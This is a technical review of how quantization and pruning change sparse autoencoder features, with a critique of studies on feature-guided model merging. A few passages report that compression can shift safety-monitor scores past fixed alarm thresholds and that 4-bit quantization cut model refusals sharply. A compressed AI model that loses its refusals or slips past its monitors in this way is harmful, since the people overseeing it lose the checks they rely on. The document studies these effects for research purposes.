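| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | +2.3% | 86.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +14.7% | 62.4% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +71.2% | 38.0% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +371% | 14.5% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of its active features degraded, the clearest case of damage that perplexity did not reflect. The improvement was between 6.3% and 6.7% on five random samples of text, and 6.5% when Duan gave the model up to 2,048 tokens of context instead of 256, so it isn't a sampling accident. Duan suggests that the rounding acted as mild regularization, but did not test this.

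But the unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 459 with the short context and 46 with the long one, which is poor for a model of this size. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of the same model's weights and still measured a loss of 3.125 (a perplexity of about 23). They used different text, but the gap suggests that something in Duan's setup kept Gemma from predicting normally. Noise can help a model whose predictions are confidently wrong, so the improvement at 7 bits might not recur in a model that is working well.

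At 6 bits, no Gemma feature fell below a correlation of 0.5, so rounding had degraded features without destroying them. The survival rate of 51.3% depends heavily on Duan's cutoff, because the median correlation of 0.903 was almost equal to it. For Pythia at 6 bits, Duan found that 80% of features survived with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95.

The choice of layer matters even more. In Duan's Pythia experiments, 99.95% of features survived at layer 2 with 6 bits, compared with 62% at layer 4, although Duan says that the result holds at both layers. The difference may arise because rounding errors from more layers have built up by layer 4, or because the layer 4 SAE is more sensitive to them. The survival rate at one layer is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the model.

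Engineers use 8 or 4 bits more often than 6 or 7. In Duan's experiments, perplexity and feature survival both looked fine at 8 bits and bad at 4. But simple rounding is a crude way to reach 4 bits. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compressed Gemma 3 4B and 12B to 4 bits with a widely used library, and their loss rose by 2.0% and 2.7%, compared with about 6% for Duan's 4-bit Gemma. Most engineers would need to know how many individual features survive the better 4-bit methods, and we don't know that yet.

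### Which features degrade

Duan could predict which features would survive at 6 bits using only statistics of the original model. The best single predictor was a feature's peak strength. A predictor that combined this with average strength, firing rate and the concentration of the feature's activity had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, meaning it ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 92% to 97% of the time. Duan's explanation is that only strong features stand out above the noise from rounding.

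Pruning degraded much the same features as rounding. Duan pruned by magnitude until perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit model, which took 17.5% sparsity in Pythia and about 16% in Gemma. Of the features that failed to survive rounding or pruning, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma survived neither. The Gemma figure is about as high as it could be, because pruning affected more features than rounding did (61% against 49%). Pruning also degraded almost every feature that rounding degraded. Across all active features, the damage scores for rounding and pruning had a rank correlation of 0.98 in both models.

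How vulnerable a feature is thus seems to depend more on the feature itself, or on how the SAE detects it, than on the compression method. A useful control would be to add random noise to the activations, matched in size to the change caused by compression. If the noise degraded the same features, the survival scores would identify fragile features but would not show anything specific to rounding or pruning. In either case, an engineer could list the fragile features before changing any weights.

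### Does a blurred feature mean changed behaviour?

Duan did not test whether interventions on blurred features still work, and names this as the next step. Duan did measure how far rounding moved Gemma's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes next-token probabilities. The average change was 0.31 at 8 bits, 0.58 at 7 bits and 1.00 at 6 bits. The 7-bit model's logits were therefore further from the original's than the 8-bit model's were, even though its perplexity was better. Some of this change may be harmless, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

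Directions estimated from many examples seem to change less under compression than single features do. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions added to the activations at runtime to change behaviour. They computed the vectors separately for the original and quantized versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized models' vectors was 0.989–0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945–0.990 at 4 bits. Steering towards positive or negative sentiment also reduced maths accuracy by about as much at 8 bits as in the original models, but the 4-bit results were too uncertain to tell. Averaging over many examples probably removes much of the token-level noise that lowers a single feature's correlation.

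These similarities need a baseline, because two estimates of the same direction differ even if the model hasn't changed. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) measured this baseline for the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in Qwen2.5 1.5B, by splitting the prompts in half and estimating the direction from each half. Within the 4-bit model, the two estimates had an average cosine similarity of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The similarity between the 4-bit and original directions was only 0.965, so quantization had rotated the direction slightly. Varshney detected no rotation at 8 bits. Bhandari and Wade's 4-bit similarities may also include some real rotation, but probably not enough to stop steering from working.

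Monitoring is easier to disrupt, because an alarm usually depends on a fixed threshold. Varshney simulated a monitor whose scores all shifted by the same amount. The ranking of the examples and the AUC stayed the same, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%. Resetting the threshold recovered 91% of the loss, but only 17–37% when the signal had become weaker relative to the noise. Correlation can also miss a problem with the threshold. A feature that fires at half its old strength on every token has a correlation of 1 with the original, but it may never reach the threshold.

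Compression can also change a model's behaviour without affecting the usual measures. Varshney cites an experiment by Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantization cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while output quality held steady. The experiment does not link this change to particular features. To test for a link, researchers would need to compare interventions on surviving and degraded features in the same quantized model.

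### Feature survival after pruning

Borobia and colleagues used the retraining method on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They pruned each model by magnitude and, separately, with Wanda, at sparsities of up to 60%, and trained three to five SAEs for most conditions. More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning. In Gemma 3 at 30% sparsity, 67% of features survived Wanda and 52% survived magnitude pruning. The corresponding rates were 79% and 21% in Gemma 2 at the same sparsity, and 71% and 51% in Llama at 50% sparsity.

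The text says that Wanda also gave consistently better perplexity than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. The paper's own figures for Gemma 3, whose unpruned perplexity is 64, contradict this:

| Sparsity | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94 | 286 | 73% | 84% |
| 30% | 333 | 822 | 52% | 67% |
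| 60% | over 1,000,000 | 110,751 | 1% | 17% |

Wanda was also worse at 40% sparsity, with a perplexity of 9,315 against 4,472 for magnitude pruning. It did better only at 50% and above, where both models were useless. Wanda may have done worse because it removed the same share of every row, whereas the magnitude method applied a single threshold to the whole network and so could remove fewer weights from sensitive layers. The Wanda run may also have been faulty, since Wanda usually outperforms magnitude pruning. In either case, at 20% and 30% sparsity the model that predicted text worse had more surviving features, so survival measured this way does not show how well a model works.

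### The shared seed

The survival rates are suspect. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on the same model, only 1.1% to 3.9% of the features matched, but at low sparsity, 50% to 80% matched between the original and the pruned model. Pruning a model should not make two SAE dictionaries more alike, so the SAEs for the original and pruned models must have had something in common that the SAEs with different seeds lacked.

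The most obvious possible explanation for the high survival rates is a shared seed. Borobia and colleagues say they use "seed 0" as the reference when comparing conditions, which suggests but doesn't confirm that both SAEs started from the same random directions. They conclude that the survival rates reflect genuine effects of pruning because the rates are 18 to 29 times the match between SAEs trained with different seeds. But if the seed was shared, that gap mostly shows how much a common starting point adds to the match. The survival rate would probably have been no higher than about 4% with different seeds.

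Other researchers find much more agreement between seeds, including the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports 92% for SAEs with 512 features and 55% for those with 32,768. The matching rule is unlikely to explain the difference, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that a strict one-to-one rule and a simple nearest-match rule select nearly the same features. SAE design may contribute, since Borobia and colleagues used TopK SAEs, and EleutherAI, a research group, cites earlier work in which ReLU SAEs were quite stable across seeds. But Borobia and colleagues also trained on only 1.5 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that even 5 million were too few in their experiments.

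Comparing the pruning methods may still be informative. If two SAEs share a starting point and training recipe, differences between their dictionaries come largely from differences in the activations. In that case, the lower match rate under magnitude pruning suggests that this method changed the activations more. But the match rates don't measure the share of the model's features that survived.

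### Rare and frequent features

Rare features survived pruning better than frequent ones, which Borobia and colleagues call their most striking finding. They sorted features into five equal groups by firing rate. In Gemma 3 at 30% magnitude sparsity, 76% of the rarest group survived, compared with 15% of the most frequent group. In Llama at 50% Wanda sparsity, the figures were 91% and 23%. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. They suggest that frequent features are easier to disrupt because they encode generic information in heavily shared weights.

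A shared seed could produce the same pattern. Training changes a feature's decoder direction mainly through the tokens on which the feature is active, so a rare feature may stay closer to its random starting direction. Two SAEs with the same starting directions would then agree on their rare features even if neither had learned much about them. Researchers could check this by measuring how far each feature moved during training, or by repeating the comparison with different seeds.

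Duan also found that features with higher firing rates survived less often. Duan did not retrain an SAE, so a shared seed can't explain this result. Rarity had the largest weight in Duan's prediction model, but the predictors are correlated, and on its own rarity predicted survival much less well than peak strength did. Duan concludes only that rare features are no more fragile than others and, if anything, survive better.

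Part of Duan's pattern may come from how correlation is calculated. Noise lowers the correlation more for a feature that is always on, because its values don't vary between on and off. Suppose a feature's strength when active has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and noise with the same standard deviation is added to that strength. The correlation is 0.71 if the feature is active on every token and 0.97 if it is active on 1% of tokens. The effect only matters for very frequent features, since the correlation is still 0.97 at 10%.

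The two studies therefore agree in direction, but only Duan's result is good evidence, and it leaves out the rarest features. It covers only features that fire on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excludes 56% of Gemma's dictionary and 83% of Pythia's. A feature for an unusual request, such as one about making a weapon, might be among those excluded.

### Were the surviving features more important?

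Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more to the model's predictions. They took the 100 features that matched best between the original and pruned models and the 100 that matched worst. They switched off each one and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output at the last token of 64 prompts. The averages for the two groups differed by at most 1.2% in any of the three models, before or after pruning. In the original Gemma 3, they were 0.695 for the best-matched features and 0.696 for the worst-matched.

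They conclude that survival does not predict importance. But when they switched off a feature, they also replaced the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and these SAEs left 35–41% of the variance unexplained. That error changes the output whichever feature is switched off. A divergence of about 0.7 is also implausibly large for one feature among 9,216, many of which are inactive on the last token of a given prompt. Most of the measured effect probably came from the reconstruction error, which would hide any difference between the groups.

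The results after pruning with Wanda to 30% sparsity fit this explanation. The divergence fell in both Gemma models and rose in Llama. The SAEs' reconstruction error moved the same way, falling from 0.367 to 0.350 in Gemma 3 and from 0.409 to 0.402 in Gemma 2, and rising from 0.356 to 0.373 in Llama. Borobia and colleagues suggest instead that pruning spread information over more features in the Gemma models. One could separate the two explanations by comparing each output with that of a model running on the full reconstruction, with no feature removed.

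### Reusing the original SAE

An engineer can avoid training a new SAE if the old one still works on the compressed model. Gupte and colleagues tested this in 2025 on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, each pruned to 50% sparsity with Wanda. They compared the original SAE, pruned copies of it, and a new SAE trained on the pruned model. At layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream and the new one explained 88.3%. The pruned model's predictions stayed slightly closer to normal with the original SAE (KL score 0.989) than with the new one (0.978).

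The original SAE was often better for interventions. RAVEL tests whether changing features can alter one fact about an entity without altering others. On the residual stream, the original SAE scored 0.79 and the new one 0.63 for the country where a Nobel laureate was born. For the country a city is in, the new SAE scored higher, with 0.64 against 0.58. On MLP outputs, the original SAE scored higher for all six types of fact. However, the MLP evaluations may not be comparable. The pruned model's reported loss without any SAE should not depend on which SAE is being evaluated, but it is 5.056 in the original SAE's MLP results and 3.125 in the others.

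Gupte and colleagues also pruned the SAE itself. Removing 25% of its weights made little difference to most residual-stream scores, and they recommend this as a low-compute alternative to retraining. But the unpruned original did about as well and needs no extra work, so the main reason to prune the SAE is to save memory.

All of these tests ran on the pruned model, so they show that the original SAE is a reasonable choice for that model but don't measure how much worse the SAE performs after pruning. The later SAEBench tests by Gupte, Zhang and Khalili did measure this, but neither study checked whether each feature still fires on the same tokens.

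Reconstruction error alone can be misleading, because an SAE can reconstruct the activations of a broken model almost perfectly. Borobia and colleagues pruned half the weights of Gemma 3 1B with Wanda, then applied an official Gemma Scope SAE. The unexplained variance rose only from 0.011 to 0.024, although the pruned model's perplexity was 34,020. A few directions with very large values may dominate the variance, in which case the SAE can score well by reconstructing those directions accurately. Based on this result, Borobia and colleagues recommend reusing SAEs on models pruned with Wanda. The result was much worse in Gemma 2 2B, where the unexplained variance rose from 0.267 to 0.373 at the same sparsity.

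The LessWrong analysis found the same stability under quantization. At 4 bits, the unexplained variance was 0.0038 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.0044 in the 12B model, compared with 0.0035 and 0.0042 at full precision. Quantization moved the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's error, so the test could in principle have detected a failure. *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* rightly treats good reconstruction as necessary for identifying features, but does not establish whether the features are the same.

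### What an engineer can infer

Compression can change the features that guided it without making the choice of weights wrong, because the engineer scored the weights in the original model, where the features had their original meaning. The engineer can judge the result by how well the smaller model works. The change matters more if the engineer prunes in several rounds. After the first round, the old SAE may detect a weaker or noisier version of a feature, so its scores for the second round are less reliable. Between rounds, the engineer would need to measure the correlations again and perhaps retrain the SAE.

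A high correlation is evidence only that the original SAE still responds to the same tokens in the compressed model. An engineer can then keep a feature's label with some confidence, but needs to reset any threshold. Intervening on the feature may still have a different effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found a similar problem in image models, though it compared SAEs with different seeds rather than models before and after compression. In one setting, 208 of 512 strongly matched features failed a test of whether switching off the match had the same effect.

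A low correlation is harder to interpret. The model may have lost the concept or may now represent it in a slightly different direction, or the feature's score may have moved just across its JumpReLU threshold. If the engineer has labelled examples of the concept, they can re-estimate its direction in the compressed model, as Bhandari and Wade did for sentiment. If the new direction separates the examples as well as the old one did in the original model, the concept is still there and the SAE is out of date.

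This check can also be circular. If an engineer chooses weights to preserve certain features and then tests those same features, a good result partly reflects how the weights were chosen. The test doesn't measure changes in unprotected features or in the part of the activation that the SAE never explained. An SAE trained with another seed would give a more independent check because it divides the same activations differently, but it could still miss whatever both SAEs fail to reconstruct.

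## Can features guide the merging of models?

An engineer with two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one good at maths and the other at code, may want a single model that does both. Adding both sets of weight changes, called task vectors, to the base model takes seconds and needs no training, but the changes can interfere with each other. Researchers have tried two ways of using SAEs to reduce this interference. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, used features to decide which layers to change, and raised a small model's accuracy on number theory problems from 29.6% to 39.4%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, broke the weight changes into sparse components and combined those. Both groups report better results than ordinary methods, but neither shows that the SAE was responsible.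 Lei and colleagues did not compare their layers with randomly chosen ones, and Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same scores when they replaced the SAE with a random projection.

### Task arithmetic and interference

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) introduced the practice of adding and subtracting task vectors. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the direction of the weight change. They also added task vectors to build image classifiers that handle several tasks. Classifiers built from two vectors kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each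 task, and the best classifier built from all eight kept 91.2%. They chose the scaling factor α using held-out data.

A small example shows how two task vectors can conflict. Suppose a model has three weights, and fine-tuning changes them as follows:

τ_maths = (0.4, 0.3, 0)

τ_code = (0.02, −0.2, 0.5)

The two vectors sum to (0.42, 0.1, 0.5). The maths model needs the second weight to rise by 0.3, and the code model needs it to fall by 0.2. In the merged model it rises by 0.1, a third of what maths needs and the wrong direction for code. Averaging the vectors gives (0.21, 0.05, 0.25), which also halves the change that maths needs in the first weight, although code hardly uses that weight.

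*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems in three steps. It sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude for each weight, and averages only the entries with that sign. If we keep the two largest entries of each vector in the example, the 0.02 disappears. The second weight gets a positive sign because 0.3 is larger than 0.2, and the merged vector is (0.4, 0.3, 0.5). It keeps all of the maths changes but only one of the two important code changes.

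The trimming step barely reduces performance because most entries of a task vector are small, as *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping only the largest 20% of entries preserved nearly all of the performance. With tuned settings, TIES scored 76.9% on the language model T5-large, compared with 73.3% for task arithmetic. But this advantage may not carry over to newer models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested four model families, with twelve fine-tuned versions of each base model, on sixteen benchmarks. Only task arithmetic reliably improved on both the base model and every fine-tuned version, while TIES and several more elaborate methods lowered performance when poorly tuned. Task arithmetic with a well-chosen α is therefore a baseline that a feature-based method should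 beat.

Comparing weights one at a time can also misjudge interference. If the second weight's input is close to zero whenever the model writes code, moving that weight the wrong way barely affects performance on code. Conversely, two task vectors can conflict without changing any of the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning on maths raises one weight by 0.4, fine-tuning on code lowers another by 0.4, and the inputs to these two weights are always equal. The two changes then cancel in the layer's output, although the task vectors are orthogonal.

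*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors roughly adds their effects on layer outputs, at least in the last five blocks of the models it examined. An engineer could therefore look for conflicts between task vectors in the layer outputs, and might use sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to identify which conflicts matter.

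### Following features through a merge

Researchers used SAEs to describe merged models before using them to control merging. For *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer language model on English and Python. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on children's stories, then merged the two by moving 58% of the way along an arc between their weights. The merged model was about 20% less accurate than each specialist in that specialist's domain and about 20% more accurate than the original model.

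They trained a new SAE on each model and counted a feature as persisting if its activation strengths correlated above 0.8 with those of a feature in the next model. Only 959 features of the original model persisted in either fine-tuned model. In the merged model, they traced 1,210 features to at least one specialist, about 7% of the 16,384 features in the dictionary. Of these, 729 had emerged during fine-tuning and 481 came from the original model. A feature for variable assignment persisted throughout, but a feature for Python exceptions had no close match after fine-tuning on Lua, where the best candidate's correlation was 0.41.

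These counts probably understate how much survived, because Horn and Elliott did not correct for differences between separately trained SAEs. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) used simple classifiers instead of SAEs to test how much linguistic information, including grammar, could be extracted from merged models' activations. Merging sometimes increased this information, but the increases did not correspond to the models' scores on behavioural tests.

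### Choosing layers by specificity

Lei and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model with 34 layers, on 3,865 number theory problems. They used LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a low rank, in this case 16.

To choose layers, they used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. For each feature j in layer l, they compared its average strength on number theory with its average strength on other subjects:

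spec(l, j) = average on number theory / (average on other subjects + 0.000001)

A layer's specificity score is the highest value among its features. If a layer's most specialized feature averages 3 on number theory and 0.5 elsewhere, the layer scores 6. Lei and colleagues selected the 14 layers that scored at least 4, all within layers 14 to 32. They added the raw task vector, multiplied by 0.80, to those layers and left the other 20 unchanged.

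The edited model was tested on seven subjects from Minerva Math, a benchmark of competition problems. The "filtered" version in the table uses only the part of the task vector that lies along selected SAE directions. All values are percentages.

| Subject | Original model | Task vector in all 34 layers | Filtered, selected layers | Raw, 14 selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number theory | 29.6 | 30.0 | 33.9 | 39.4 |
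| Counting and probability | 33.3 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 41.4 |
| Algebra | 61.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
| Geometry | 30.5 | 29.2 | 31.0 | 37.2 |
| Intermediate algebra | 16.6 | 16.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| Prealgebra | 62.9 | 61.4 | 63.5 | 69.6 |
| Precalculus | 20.5 | 19.8 | 20.3 | 20.5 |

The raw version improved five subjects significantly. Neither the filtered version nor the task vector in all layers improved any subject significantly.

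Lei and colleagues chose α using the same 540 number theory problems on which they report results, and they mention no held-out split for this choice. The resulting bias is probably small, because accuracy stayed between 37.8% and 39.4% for every reported α from 0.70 to 1.10. They also tried more than 30 configurations in total, but multiplying the p-value of 0.0007 by 30 to correct for this still gives 0.021, so the edited model is probably better than the original on this benchmark.

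It is less clear what the edit taught the model. Scores on prealgebra and geometry each rose by 6.7 points, although all the training problems were about number theory. Those problems came from the training set of MATH, the dataset on which the benchmark is based. The model may have learned something useful in every subject, such as how to format a solution so that the automatic scorer recognizes the answer.

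### Did the features pick the right layers?

Adding the full task vector to every layer at α = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model. Since the best all-layer version reached only 30.0%, ordinary fine-tuning seems not to have helped with number theory. The gain appeared only when Lei and colleagues left most layers unchanged. They may have found the layers that matter for number theory, or the full edit may have been so large that leaving out almost any 20 layers would have helped. A comparison with randomly chosen layers would distinguish these explanations, but they did not run one.

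Testing a smaller α in all layers would also have been informative. Lei and colleagues propose that the best α multiplied by the number of layers is about 11.2, which predicts an α of 0.33 for 34 layers. They tested values from 0.70 to 1.20 for their 14 layers and do not state the range for the all-layer version. If they used the same range, they never tested the full merge near 0.33. The rule is doubtful, though, since the product was 17 for a 17-layer version.

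The comparison of layer choices gives some indirect evidence. In the table, z is the gain in number theory accuracy divided by its standard error, and values above 1.96 count as significant.

| Layers edited | Number of layers | α | z | Subjects improved significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at least 4 | 14 | 0.80 | 3.41 | 5 |
| Score at least 4, without layers 30–32 | 11 | 1.00 | 3.22 | 6 |
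| Layers 17–27, chosen by hand | 11 | 0.90 | 2.59 | 3 |
| Score at least 3.5 | 17 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 6 |
| Seven high-scoring layers | 7 | not stated | 2.02 | 1 |
| Score at least 4.5 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0 |
| All | 34 | not stated | 0.13 | 0 |

Raising the cutoff from 4 to 4.5 removed layers 14, 15 and 24, which had the lowest scores of the 14, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. Removing layers 30–32 made little difference, although layer 31 had the highest score in the model. If the score measured how much a layer matters, removing the high-scoring layers should have reduced the gain more. Lei and colleagues conclude that the cutoff of 4 separates specialized layers from the rest and that differences in score above it mean little. This fits the two comparisons but not the seven-layer result. Editing those seven layers gave a significant gain, but editing the eleven layers with scores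 of at least 4.5, which include all seven, did not.

The hand-picked block of middle layers is the closest thing to a control. Its accuracy on number theory was about two points lower than that of the 14 selected layers, which is within sampling error. Nine of its eleven layers are also among the 14, so the comparison is weak evidence for or against the selection.

The score also ignores what fine-tuning changed, because it depends only on where number theory features fire. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that these can differ. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and used frozen SAEs to compare its features before and after. For a task about whether one sentence implies another, activations in layer 22 kept a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, while the similarity of the feature strengths fell to 0.557. Many of the features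 that switched on or off had no obvious link to the task. Of the ten features examined in that layer, four were for computer code. A layer with strong number theory features may therefore not be the one where fine-tuning makes its most useful changes.

It is also unclear how Lei and colleagues calculated the score. They report between 1 and 24 features per layer with a specificity above 1. A feature passes that threshold if it is even slightly more active on number theory than on other subjects, so hundreds or thousands of the 16,384 features would probably pass. Lei and colleagues may have preselected features in a way that the paper doesn't describe.

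### Why did filtering the task vector fail?

The filtered version kept 2.1% of the task vector's norm with 16,384 features per layer and 3.5% with 262,144. Lei and colleagues call this quantity "energy", although that term usually refers to the squared norm. They conclude that SAE directions and task vectors have different geometry, because SAE directions describe activations and task vectors describe changes in weights.

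The loss alone doesn't support this conclusion. Lei and colleagues label both filtered versions "rank-3" without defining the term. The likeliest meaning is that they kept the part of each weight change whose output lies along three SAE directions. Activations in this model have 2,560 entries. Three random directions would keep on average 3/2560 of the squared norm, and so a share of the norm equal to

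√(3/2560) = 0.034

or 3.4%. This calculation does not appear in the paper. It suggests that any three directions chosen without regard to the task vector would have discarded about 97% of it. A retained share of 3.5% is what chance predicts, and 2.1% is only somewhat lower.

The calculation depends on what "rank-3" means, and the printed formula doesn't make this clear. It multiplies the weight change by an SAE direction on both sides, which yields a single number instead of a matrix. If Lei and colleagues restricted both the inputs and the outputs of a square matrix to each of three directions, this would preserve only about 0.07% of the norm by chance, and 2.1% would be a sign of alignment.

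The filtered edit was also very small. At its best α of 0.70, it changed the weights by about 1.5% of the task vector's norm, compared with 80% for the raw version. Lei and colleagues do not report a filtered edit scaled up to the size of the raw one, so the poor result may reflect the edit's size rather than its direction. Number theory accuracy still rose by 4.3 points, which could easily be noise (z = 1.50) but hardly suggests that what remained after filtering was useless. By the same test, the 5.5-point gap between the filtered and raw versions on number theory falls just short of significance (z about 1.9). The raw version was probably better overall, since it scored higher on all seven subjects.

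Their geometric argument is only partly right. When a weight matrix writes to the residual stream, its output is an activation, so it makes sense to ask how much of a weight change affects a given feature direction. Matrices inside the MLP produce outputs in a different space, where a residual-stream direction has no direct meaning. Filtering through three random directions, and through SAE directions at matched size, would test the argument better. Other methods build a weight edit directly from a feature direction instead of filtering an existing edit, so this result provides little evidence about them.

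### Perplexity and a second task vector

In an earlier search for the best α in each layer, Lei and colleagues ranked candidates by perplexity on held-out text. The three best candidates differed by about 0.4 in perplexity and about 1.3 points in number theory accuracy, and the one with the lowest perplexity was not the most accurate. The perplexity ranking had close to zero correlation with accuracy on number theory and on counting and probability, so they switched to ranking by accuracy.

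This is very weak evidence because there are only three candidates per subject. A difference of 1.3 points is seven problems out of 540, which is less than the sampling error. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't support a general claim, but they offer a plausible reason why perplexity can be misleading. Perplexity averages over tokens, so one wrong digit in fluent text barely affects it, whereas a maths solution is right or wrong as a whole.

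The experiments described so far added a single task vector to the model it came from, which is editing rather than merging. Lei and colleagues also tried a merge by adding a second task vector, for counting and probability. At half strength, the second vector lowered the number theory z from 3.41 to 2.65. At full strength, z fell to −0.74, and algebra accuracy dropped to about 50%, from 61.3% in the original model. Choosing layers by specificity score had given largely the same layers for both subjects, so the two edits still overlapped.

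They attribute the collapse to interference between the vectors, but the size of the combined edit may have contributed. The sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either. With the number theory vector alone, accuracy had already started to fall at α = 1.20, but algebra was still better than in the original model, so size probably doesn't explain everything. Shrinking the combined edit to the length of a single task vector would help separate the two causes. Sign conflicts may also have contributed, but Lei and colleagues leave a combination with TIES to future work.

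### A dictionary of weight changes

Zhang and colleagues avoid the mismatch between activations and weights by training SAEs on the task vectors. The resulting features are recurring patterns of weight change and don't fire on tokens. Their TopK SAEs rebuild part of a task vector from 32 features. The training loss also penalizes features with similar directions and pushes rarely used features to reconstruct what the others miss.

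The reported settings imply that these patterns are small. If 32 active features are 8.33% of the dictionary, the dictionary has 384 features. That is four times the size of the input, so each input has only 96 numbers. A weight matrix has millions, so Zhang and colleagues must have cut or compressed the task vectors into short pieces, a step the paper doesn't describe.

To merge two models, the method compares how their task vectors use each feature. If the cosine similarity is at least 0.0001, it treats the feature as shared and averages the two strengths, so 3 and 2 become 2.5. Otherwise, it treats the feature as specific to one task and adds the strengths, so a feature that only one task uses, at strength 3, stays at 3. The method then decodes the merged strengths and adds the result to the base model.

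This procedure resembles task arithmetic more than it first appears to. The decoder is linear, so if z₁ and z₂ are the strengths for two tasks,

W_dec (z₁ + z₂) = W_dec z₁ + W_dec z₂ ≈ τ₁ + τ₂

Leaving aside any decoder bias, adding task-specific features has the same effect as adding the reconstructed task vectors. In the earlier example, one feature might raise the second weight while another lowers it. Maths uses the first feature at strength 0.3 and code uses the other at 0.2. Both features count as task-specific, and decoding their sum still raises the weight by 0.1, so the conflict remains.

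In the selected layers, the method averages shared features instead of adding them as task arithmetic does, and it loses the part of the task vectors that the SAE can't reconstruct, about 15% of the variance. Averaging keeps changes common to several tasks from accumulating, which may help when merging four models. A smaller α would also reduce this accumulation, but it would weaken the task-specific changes too.

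Zhang and colleagues also prove that a sparse dictionary reduces interference if its directions interact less than those underlying the original task vectors. They measure the interaction between two weight changes by their effects on activations, which is the right measure for the case of equal inputs described earlier. However, they train the SAE only on weights, so training doesn't ensure that its directions interact less by this measure, and they don't test whether this holds.

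### Choosing layers by sensitivity

Training an SAE took about six minutes per layer, so Zhang and colleagues applied the method to only 16 of 197 "layers" and merged the other 181 by plain addition. They seem to count each weight matrix as a layer, since the models have 28 transformer blocks with seven large matrices each.

They selected the 16 without using features. They changed the weights of one layer by a small random amount in both directions and measured the difference in loss on sample problems for each task. They repeated this with several random directions, ranked the layers each time, and averaged the ranks, which are less affected than raw losses by an occasional extreme value. The procedure took about eight minutes.

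### Results on Qwen2.5

Zhang and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B models for maths, code and instruction following. Their method averaged 68.5, compared with 67.7 for task arithmetic and 64.3 to 67.3 for seven other methods. It scored 85.2 in maths, against 83.9 for task arithmetic, and 45.8 in instruction following, against 45.5. In code it scored 0.6 points higher than task arithmetic, a difference of one problem on a 164-problem test.

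The advantage was larger in a merge of four models based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The baselines included Fisher merging, which weights each change by an estimate of its importance, and DARE and DELLA, which randomly drop some changes. TSV-Merge compresses the changes in each layer with a matrix decomposition. Two other baselines averaged 20.4 and 22.5.

| Method | Maths | General knowledge | Code | Safety | Published average | Average with equal task weights |
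|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 51.6 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 50.6 | 36.5 | 41.2 |
| DELLA | 54.0 | 30.7 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 33.7 | 35.9 |
| TSV-Merge | 52.0 | 33.0 | 15.0 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| TIES | 51.1 | 15.4 | 32.9 | 61.1 | 29.5 | 40.1 |
| DARE with TIES | 52.2 | 15.0 | 31.7 | 49.9 | 27.7 | 37.2 |
| Fisher merging | 60.8 | 11.3 | 36.6 | 39.0 | 25.9 | 36.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 33.7 | 8.2 | 0.0 | 41.6 | 15.5 | 20.9 |

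The published average puts the method 2.8 points ahead of the best baseline, DELLA, but it counts general knowledge four times, once for each of the test's subject areas. If each task is given equal weight, the published scores yield a lead of only about one point, and TIES becomes the best baseline. The general knowledge questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Scores far below that probably mean the merged model failed to give answers in the expected form.

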